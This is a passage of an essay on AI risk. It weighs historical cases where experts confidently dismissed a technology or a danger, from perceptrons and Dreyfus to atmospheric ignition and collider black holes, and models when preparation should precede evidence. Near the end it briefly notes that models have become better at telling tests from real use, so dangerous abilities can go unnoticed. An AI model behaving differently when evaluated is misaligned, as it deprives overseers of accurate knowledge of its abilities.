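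Papert admits there was "some hostility" behind the research, partly because he thought people were wasting money on neural networks. But he says readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were useless, although more than half of it described surprising things that perceptrons could do. In 1988 he also thought the story of powerful new networks was "seriously exaggerated", which was a second misjudgment.

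Perceptrons are about as simple as a learning machine can be, and Papert and Minsky had each worked on them for years. Yet when they tried to prove theorems about them, it sometimes took years to prove an intuition or discover that it was badly wrong. Papert came away with respect for "the extraordinary difficulty of being sure" of what a computer system can or cannot do. Language models are vastly more complicated than perceptrons, but many people judge their limits after trying a few questions.

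It is unclear how much the guess delayed AI. Liu, in *The Perceptron Controversy*, blames the decline of neural networks in the 1960s on technical obstacles to making them larger. A computer engineer commenting on the essay argued that large networks would have been too demanding for the hardware of the time. Another commenter estimated that 1960s circuits could have trained a successful 1990s backgammon program in about a day, if anyone had known the method. If so, the field was held back more by not knowing the method than by its hardware, and discouraging people from looking for it may have delayed AI significantly.

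Minsky and Papert had themselves warned against too much scepticism. They wrote in their introduction that the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggerated claims in the field's early days had, on balance, been more wrong than the enthusiasts.

### LeCun's table and Marcus's wall

In January 2022, LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought this was so obvious that no text explained it. Within about a year, chatbots trained only on text were correctly answering that the object would move.

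LeCun was right that people rarely write down what everyone knows. But they do write about spilling drinks, carrying trays and moving furniture, and a model can learn from many such descriptions a general rule that none of them states. His example was unusually valuable because he named a specific task and ruled out every future system of a certain kind, however large, so anyone could check whether he was right. The failure of that prediction does not refute his wider view that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, for which he has other reasons.

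Two months after LeCun's interview, Gary Marcus published an article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Many readers took the title to mean that progress was about to stop, and on that reading it was wrong. That June, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a reply to Scott Alexander, Marcus explained that by "wall" he had meant the abilities that did not improve as models got larger. He cited a new study with 442 authors, which found that larger models did better on many tasks but that other tasks would need "new approaches, rather than scale alone".

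Marcus also complained that Alexander had portrayed him as claiming proof. He treated the failures of large models as evidence and gave probabilities, much as Jeffrey would have advised. He was 90% sure that AI would need a paradigm shift to reach general intelligence, while Alexander was 60% sure. He was 80% sure that it would need symbol manipulation, as in early symbolic AI, while Alexander put this at 34%. He thought there was less than a 20% chance that scaling up existing types of network would be enough on its own.

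These estimates are difficult to score even now. Marcus promised to post a video admitting his mistake if a model "just like GPT-3", only bigger, could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. Later models became much better at such things, but besides making them bigger, developers trained them on people's ratings and on written reasoning, and connected them to other programs. Marcus had said he would count it as a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system with, for example, a separate memory for storing facts as symbols. He could therefore count some of today's systems as a success for his prediction, while others would call them improved language models.

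Despite his claim, Marcus signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey is better evidence of what researchers believed than any single critic's article, but its terms are also poorly defined. "Current approaches" in early 2025 already included training on written reasoning, but it is unclear how many later changes the phrase covers. "Unlikely" is vague too, and a respondent who meant a 20% chance would have little reason to oppose preparing. The question was also about general intelligence, not danger.

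| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No model will learn from text that objects move with the table they are on (LeCun, 2022) | Refuted |
| Deep learning is about to stop improving (a common reading of Marcus's title, 2022) | Refuted |
| Larger versions of 2022's networks will not be enough for general intelligence (Marcus) | Open, and hard to test because developers now change much more than size |
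| General intelligence will need symbol manipulation (Marcus) | Open; the answer may depend on whether a language model that uses other software counts |
| Scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce general intelligence (76% in the AAAI survey, 2025) | Open; depends on which changes count as "current approaches" |

### What forecasters expected

Individual quotations are easy to cherry-pick, so it helps to look at forecasts from a whole group. The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts disagreed about extinction also included questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. Four of these were about how well AI would do on particular tests.

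| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this very improbable, though the experts gave it almost four times the superforecasters' probability. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters would have given all four a chance of about one in 32,000, and the experts about one in 500. But the results were far from independent, since faster AI progress would raise all the scores at once, so it is fairer to say that each group made one large mistake about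 the speed of progress than four separate ones.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the superforecasters expected machines to remove about 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Some forecasts about AI have also been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a test of whether models can fix real software faults. The best score was 72% when people made their forecasts, and some expected it to approach 90% by the end of 2025, but it finished closer to 80%.

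The tournament doesn't show that the experts' estimate of extinction risk (3%) is better than the superforecasters' (0.38%). The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the people who forecast the near future best were about as worried about extinction as the others.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, sixteen months after the Olympiad result, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Independent checkers have confirmed the proof, and Williams thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Earlier in 2026, AI had produced a computer-checked proof that settled another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar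 reward.

Olympiad problems are hard, but their setters already know the answers, and contestants have a few hours to find them. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Anyone who argued that language models could only rearrange what people had already written now has to explain how one helped to find this proof. They could still argue that the model could not have done it alone, because a mathematician worked with Claude and a symbolic program checked the result. Marcus could cite that program as an example of the combination he had recommended.

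Some forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they once did. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date from 2031 to about 2028. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now think that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

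The AI Futures Project's new dates are still a forecast, based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. METR reported a similar finding about Anthropic, so the new dates are not wholly separate evidence for someone who has already taken that finding into account. Williams mentions that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario in 2021 that has matched developments up to 2026 surprisingly well. That is a reason to take him seriously, though when many people make predictions, a few will do well partly by luck.

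METR's measurements of what models can do are more direct evidence. Its researchers time how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Williams, this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly tripled each year. Since 2024 it has doubled every three to four months, a rate of 8 to 16 times per year.

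By the same measure, a model fails at half of the longest tasks credited to it. That failure rate is acceptable for a mathematician who can discard failed attempts, but not for an airline or a hospital. Models are also weak at open-ended research, which requires choosing a worthwhile question and judging whether the answer is interesting. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan. Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check every step and a model can keep trying until a proof passes.

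None of this establishes that language models are dangerous. Proving a theorem about prime numbers harms nobody and doesn't require deceiving anyone, obtaining a virus or breaking into computers. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos are much closer to an ability that could cause serious harm.

Mathematical results can still raise a reasonable person's estimate of the danger by weakening their belief in a ceiling. The researcher in the example was 90% sure of a ceiling and gave language models a 10% chance of becoming dangerous without one, so her overall estimate was 1%, below the invented threshold of 2%. If the events of 2026 reduce her confidence in the ceiling to 70%, her estimate rises to 3%, and she should support preparing. She has no reason to change the other 10%, because the Riemann hypothesis has no bearing on whether a more capable system would do harm.

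## Confident dismissals that proved right, and false alarms

Experts are often right when they say something cannot happen, but few people retell those cases. In the 1940s, physicists had to judge whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and half a century later others had to judge whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Both groups correctly concluded that it would not, and the experiments went ahead. They had better reasons for their conclusions than most people have for predicting a ceiling for AI.

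### Setting fire to the air

Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. If an atomic bomb started this fusion and the energy heated the surrounding air enough to continue it, the reaction could spread around the world. Rudner was thinking of this danger when he wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before going ahead.

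In a classified report in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against the idea that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. If the losses are larger than the gains, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure, for example by assuming that two nuclei would react whenever they touched.

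Even then, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature they considered. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which they called disquieting. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, about the size of a large house, and in a fireball that large a second process would have removed even more energy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

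"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" ends less confidently, saying that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It rules out one disaster but does not treat this as proof that the bombs were safe. It warns that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

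Later work strengthened their conclusion. The physicist Hans Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore calculated that igniting the sea would require about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and a bomb some 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

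The best-known estimate of the risk is much less reliable than the physics. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses a 1959 interview in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the tests if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million amounts to an expected 7,000 deaths. Kent found nothing in the 1946 report that would yield such a figure. Bethe told him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

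### Strangelets and the Moon

The New York collider whose safety argument took about 30 steps raised a similar question. Some people feared it would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. This could happen only if strangelets can be stable, if they can have a negative charge and if the collider could make them. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt all three.

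They also had a natural experiment, since cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. A similar argument, based on how often stars explode, gave the published risk limit of two in a billion per year.

That limit is an upper bound, not an estimate. If a factory has gone 1,000 days without an accident, its managers can be fairly sure that the daily chance of one is below 0.3%, but the true chance could be far lower. Kent stressed that the collider's true risk was zero if current theory was right. He objected to people who said the bound was reassuring enough on its own, and argued that they should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were really that high. A risk at the bound comes to one in 50 million over the planned ten years, or an expected 120 deaths among the six billion people then alive. Kent doubted that anyone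 would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

Some of the reassurances were mistaken. One group of physicists wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their own bound allowed up to a 63% chance that it would destroy the Earth in that time. Another group described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error" and removed the remark after Kent criticised it.

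Kent wanted a far stricter standard. British guidelines for radioactive waste limited the risk of killing about five people to one in a million per year. He argued that a consistent limit on the risk of killing everyone would be well below one in a quadrillion per year. His earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had called even a one-in-a-million chance of an error in the safety argument "alarmingly high".

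Kent accepted that his standard leaves out the benefits of the research and might prevent some experiments. The action threshold is less demanding. At $10 million a life, six billion lives are worth $60 quadrillion. If a year of further safety research had cost $60 million (an invented figure) and removed the whole risk, it would have been worthwhile for any risk above one in a billion. The bound of one in 50 million was well above that, so Kent was right that the bound was not enough by itself. The physicists' conclusion was sound because of their theoretical arguments, which they had treated in public as almost unnecessary.

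Kent also recommended that people agree in advance on an acceptable level of risk, and that the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment. Physicists who have spent years building a collider want to switch it on, just as AI companies want to release their models.

### Black holes that never evaporate

Physicists still conclude that colliders won't create dangerous black holes, but they have had to change their argument. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), an early explanation of why colliders could not make black holes relied on assumptions that advances in string theory later undermined. Physicists could still argue that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts, but nobody had seen this happen.

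Giddings and Mangano (2008) thought there was a very strong case that any black hole made by CERN's new Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, they nevertheless assumed that it would not, and asked whether it could then swallow the Earth.

Cosmic rays already hit the Earth with more energy than the collider could produce, but the Earth's survival doesn't by itself show that the collider is safe. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would travel so fast that, if it had no electric charge, it might pass straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to remain inside it. Giddings and Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes.

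In the theories that allow colliders to make black holes, space has extra dimensions, and gravity behaves differently below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the distance. Where Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star.

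Their argument also avoids the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found, because astronomers would still be alive to notice that white dwarfs were missing. It works even if black holes do not evaporate, so it remains a defence if the first one fails.

### Dreyfus and the alchemists

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known critic of early AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He saw the same pattern throughout the field. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation after some quick early successes, and the remaining problems had turned out to be the hard ones. Dreyfus also pointed out that a geometry proof found by a program was already known in about 300 AD, although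 a leading scientist had praised the program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years.

Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. People use context to understand a sentence, without listing every fact that might be relevant, and they can leave an idea vague until they need to make it precise. But a programmer has to spell everything out for a computer. He therefore expected computers to do well at tasks with simple, explicit rules, and to fail at everyday language and at recognising varied or distorted patterns. Progress in those areas, he wrote, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and the only known prototype was the human brain.

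He was largely right about symbolic AI. Nobody ever wrote down enough rules for a computer to hold an ordinary conversation. Symbolic AI was the main form of AI from the 1950s through the 1990s, according to the Computer History Museum. Deep learning has since overtaken it, although many of the algorithms behind web searches and driving directions still come from symbolic AI.

But Dreyfus's claim covered digital computers in general, and language models are a new kind of program running on the same type of machine. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished two rival approaches from the 1950s, one that used computers to manipulate symbols and another that used them to model the brain. Hubert's 1965 claim would have held up much better if he had limited it to the first approach.

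Dreyfus also made a mistake about chess, though a smaller one than is sometimes claimed. He wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". This was a claim only about existing programs, but it was probably already false. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* describes a program by MIT students that could beat amateurs by 1962. In 1967 Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, lost to a newer MIT program, Mac Hack VI. A review of his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in The New York Review of Books called this defeat more interesting than his story about a program losing to a ten-year-old in 1960.

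Dreyfus's theoretical argument about chess was a more serious error. To judge whether a piece is in danger, a player has to consider what defends it, who is ahead and whether a capture would expose a king. Those questions depend on whether other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that a program would have to either use a crude definition of danger and play badly, or reason in circles. He had not allowed for a program that combined a crude definition with an enormous amount of searching. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, lacked the human ability that Dreyfus had described but made up for it by examining about 200 million positions a second.

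Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked another of Dreyfus's arguments, that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against human players.

Dreyfus's opponents were wrong too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. The theorem took nineteen if the four-colour theorem counts, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised that proof themselves in 1976 and used a computer to check its many cases. Claude's much larger part in proving the Riemann hypothesis came almost seventy years after the prediction. Simon was right that computers could do these things, but anyone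 who planned for them to happen by 1967 would have been badly misled.

### The Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would use many processors at once to reason from logical rules. The planners wanted machines that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times as many as an ordinary workstation. The project alarmed other governments. Britain and the European Community set up their own programmes, and the US Department of Defense spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative.

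Japan spent roughly $320 million and produced several working machines, but they failed commercially. In June 1992 the *New York Times* described them as the country's "lost generation", in an article that Thayer Watkins has excerpted online. The reporter also credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers.

The project failed to turn logic into a practical basis for AI, as Dreyfus would have expected. But its machines also failed because ordinary processors improved so quickly that companies could buy something faster and cheaper off the shelf. That second reason had little to do with the limits of logical rules, so the failure does not prove that symbolic AI had reached its ceiling. The planners were early with their other idea, using many processors at once. Developers now train language models on chips that do this.

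The project was a false alarm for the governments that feared Japanese dominance in computing. Some of their spending was still useful, because it paid for research they might have wanted anyway.

### The dispute over nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule and could also copy themselves. He expected enormous benefits but wrote that replicating assemblers would threaten life on Earth. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought such machines were impossible. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between them in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

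Smalley had argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his assemblers would hold whole molecules in position to react as intended, without using such fingers. He added that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, already worked without them.

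Smalley then asked what kind of chemistry Drexler had in mind. He argued that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon, so an assembler that relied on them could not build most modern technology. An assembler that worked without water would need chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would use no enzymes, and that computers and conveyors would bring the molecules together precisely enough to avoid most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and compared it to pushing a boy and a girl together to make them fall in love.

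Smalley and Drexler each put the burden of proof on the other. Smalley took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed the idea could not work. Drexler suggested that Smalley attacked imaginary fingers because nobody had found a valid criticism of his actual proposal, and asked for an independent review. The New Atlantis (2004) sided with Drexler, holding that no critic had sustained a scientific case against him. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do.

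Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so Smalley's prediction has held. His argument is weaker than the physicists' arguments about the atmosphere and black holes, because he showed only that one design would fail and said he knew of no chemistry for another. He also had a reason to want the idea dismissed, since he feared that talk of dangers would make nanotechnology lose public support. Drexler also worried about losing support but thought that "false claims of impossibility" would eventually cause a backlash.

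Drexler quoted Smalley, at first without naming him, as saying that when scientists call something possible, they probably underestimate how long it will take, and that when they call it impossible, they are probably wrong. So far, there is more evidence that Drexler underestimated the time needed than that Smalley was wrong to call Drexler's proposal impossible.

### An early warning about text

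In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it released only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

As a warning about GPT-2 itself, this was a false alarm. It did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for the full model, and some of them accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Repeated false alarms could make people stop listening, as the villagers did in Roulston and Smith's version of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf".

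OpenAI's warning about the paradigm was early. The company correctly predicted a kind of misuse, but the model it named was too weak for it. In 2024 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used its much more capable models for covert political campaigns, although most of those campaigns had attracted little attention. Delaying the earlier model also gave people some practice at releasing a model in stages, which would have been useful even if later models had been no better.

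### Forecasts that came too soon

Predictions of rapid progress can be as overconfident as claims that a paradigm has a ceiling. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016, and many of them used AI to help read scans. That year Hinton said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

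That is partly fair, because software has become very good at finding certain diseases in scans. But his advice was about how many people to train, and radiologists also examine patients, perform procedures and discuss treatment with other doctors. Hospitals that had followed it would now be short of staff. A correct forecast about an ability can still lead to a bad decision if the job requires more than that ability.

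Makers of self-driving cars were also too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be using them within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of the following year, and it did not. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Arizona in 2020. Brin was about three years early if a service in one area counts, and much further off if he meant a car that could go anywhere. But anyone who concluded in 2018 that the technology had failed was also wrong, because by 2025 Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities.

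Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, AI was clearly not writing 90% of the code across the software industry. That October Amodei said it was doing so on many teams at Anthropic, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Whether he was wrong or merely early depends on whose code he meant. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because an engineer may spend more time deciding what to build and checking the result than typing. A program that writes 90% of the code may therefore do much less than 90% of the work.

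Each of these forecasters had seen a system do something impressive and underestimated how long it would take to handle unusual cases, or to change the organisations that would use it. Narayanan and Kapoor give much the same reasons for expecting AI to transform society slowly. But all three technologies kept improving after the deadlines passed, so a missed deadline is good evidence against the forecaster's judgement but poor evidence that the technology can't improve further.

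### How lists of predictions mislead

Nobody has a complete list of confident dismissals. Suppose experts made 1,000 of them and 50 proved wrong. Writers remember 40 of the wrong ones, because they make good stories, but only 10 of the right ones. Anyone who collects the remembered cases will find that 80% of dismissals were wrong, although the true figure is 5%. Sceptics who collect failed predictions of revolutionary technology introduce the opposite bias. The forecasting tournament was more useful than either kind of list because its organisers wrote down the questions before anyone knew the answers.

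Even an accurate rate of how often confident dismissals fail would not give the probability that an AI paradigm is dangerous, because a paradigm with no limit on its capabilities might still be harmless. The rate would also depend on which dismissals people counted, since dismissing perpetual motion has little in common with dismissing language models.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a computer will never do something, but no number of years can confirm it. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, as the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat him in all four games of a match. Levy was right because he had set a time limit, and anyone who took his win as evidence that no computer would ever beat him was wrong. Smalley set no time limit, so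 his claim could still prove false.

### Comparing good dismissals with bad ones

The reasons behind a dismissal are a better guide than the number of dismissals that have held.

| Dismissal | Main reason | Does the reason cover other methods? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere** | Hot air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it | Yes, for any realistic bomb | Correct |
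| **A collider cannot make a black hole that destroys the Earth** | Dense stars have survived similar collisions | Yes, for any collider of similar energy | Correct |
| **Nobody will get useful power from atoms** (Rutherford) | Most protons miss the nucleus | No; neutrons worked | Wrong |
| **Digital computers will not master everyday language** (Dreyfus) | Programmers cannot write down all the context | No; networks learned it from text | Right about written rules, wrong about computers |
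| **Molecular assemblers are impossible** (Smalley) | No known chemistry would work | Disputed | Nobody has built one |

The physicists' dismissals held up because they were about the harm itself. The energy that burning air loses does not depend on who builds the bomb or how cleverly they design it. Rutherford and Dreyfus argued from the failure of the methods they knew, and other people found different methods that worked. Minsky and Papert argued the same way when they went beyond their proof about perceptrons.

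The physicists also reached their conclusion despite making assumptions that counted against it. The planners of Castle Bravo did this for the size of the explosion but not for the fallout. Someone who wants to dismiss a danger from language models could similarly assume that the expected ceiling does not exist and ask what else would prevent the harm. If nothing else would, the dismissal depends entirely on the ceiling.

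The 1946 report could rely on the laws of physics, but no established theory connects an AI model's size or training to the harm it could cause. AI researchers also lack a natural experiment that would show language models to be safe. The nearest thing is the human brain, which shows that a physical system can have general intelligence. This suggests that some form of AI could have it too, but does little to show whether a network trained on text could, or whether such a network would be dangerous.

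## Whether preparation can wait for evidence

Nobody can yet settle whether language models will become dangerous, but the evidence may be much better in a few years. A government that waited until then to prepare would save the cost if there turned out to be no danger, but would otherwise have to prepare in a hurry. The harm from hurrying depends mostly on lead time, meaning how long useful preparation takes compared with how much warning the government gets.

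### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible decisions, such as developing a wild area. A government that dams a canyon can't get it back if people later learn that it was worth more than they thought. If the government waits, it can still build the dam in ten years. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing the chance to use such knowledge counts against building now, even for a government that cares only about average results and not about risk.

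Both sides of the AI debate can use Arrow and Fisher's result. Stopping a research programme is easier than undoing a long ban. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is also hard to undo, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The result therefore gives governments a reason to hesitate over bans, and companies over irreversible releases, but it gives neither much reason to delay research.

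The invented example left out the option of waiting. Preparing cost 1 and averted a quarter of a loss of 200, which gave an action threshold of 2%. Suppose society can instead wait for a clear warning and prepare only if danger appears. Late preparation also costs 1 but averts only 10% of the loss, so 180 remains. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected losses are

waiting: *p* × (1 + 180) = 181*p*

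acting now: 1 + 150*p*

Preparing now is better than waiting when 31*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above about 3.2%. At 2.5%, never preparing has an expected loss of 5, preparing now 4.75 and waiting about 4.5. Someone who puts the probability of danger between 2% and 3.2% should therefore want society to prepare later, rather than now or never.

The 10% is a guess about lead time. Suppose preparation takes five years to reach its full effect, and each year of warning allows a fifth of that effect.

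| Length of the warning | Share of the loss that late preparation averts | Acting now is better if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 2.0% |
| **1 year** | 5% | 2.4% |
| **2 years** | 10% | 3.2% |
| **3 years** | 15% | 4.8% |
| **4 years** | 20% | 9.1% |
| **5 years** | 25% | Waiting is always at least as good |

Even a low probability of danger justifies preparing before there is evidence, unless the warning would last for most of the time that preparation takes. Waiting is sensible for a precaution that officials can finish in a few weeks, such as restricting access to one model. Training a generation of safety researchers takes much longer, so waiting is a poor plan there unless the danger is very unlikely.

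Waiting is also more attractive when the precaution is expensive. The hypothetical ban, which cost 40 and averted 80% of the loss, was worth imposing if the probability of danger was above 25%. If society could instead wait and impose the ban only if danger appeared, and the later ban would still avert 60% of the loss, banning now is worthwhile only if that probability is above 50%.

Sometimes the chance to act disappears before the evidence arrives. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of closing borders in a pandemic, a drastic measure that works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they know more, closing borders may no longer work.

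### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio, regularly reviews the evidence on advanced AI. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. They may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not favour either course.

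Rules based on computing power show how early action can go wrong. Some governments apply extra requirements to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. A threshold that counts only training may miss a model that gets its abilities this way.

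Waiting for evidence is also risky because tests can miss what matters. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than more reliable models to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

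The best AI systems also improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to pass. Waiting for evidence helps only if people learn about these systems faster than the systems change.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind decide for each risk whether to start work now or defer it until they know more about the abilities involved. They accept that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. If they defer work, they may later find that the worry was unfounded or that the evidence suggests a better remedy. Deferral is safer if abilities grow without sudden jumps. They expect no such jumps as long as inputs such as computing power grow steadily, though they think the overall pace may accelerate.

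### Tobacco and the demand for more evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares calls for more evidence about AI with earlier campaigns against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print both remarks beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later turned against its methods, describing the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

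The tobacco case differs from AI in that the evidence of harm was already strong by 1965. The US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and the industry's defenders were refusing to accept the evidence. People who ask for evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe are mostly asking for something that nobody has yet. The tobacco history is a good reason to set the standard of proof in advance, so that an industry can't keep raising it, but it doesn't show that the standard should be low.

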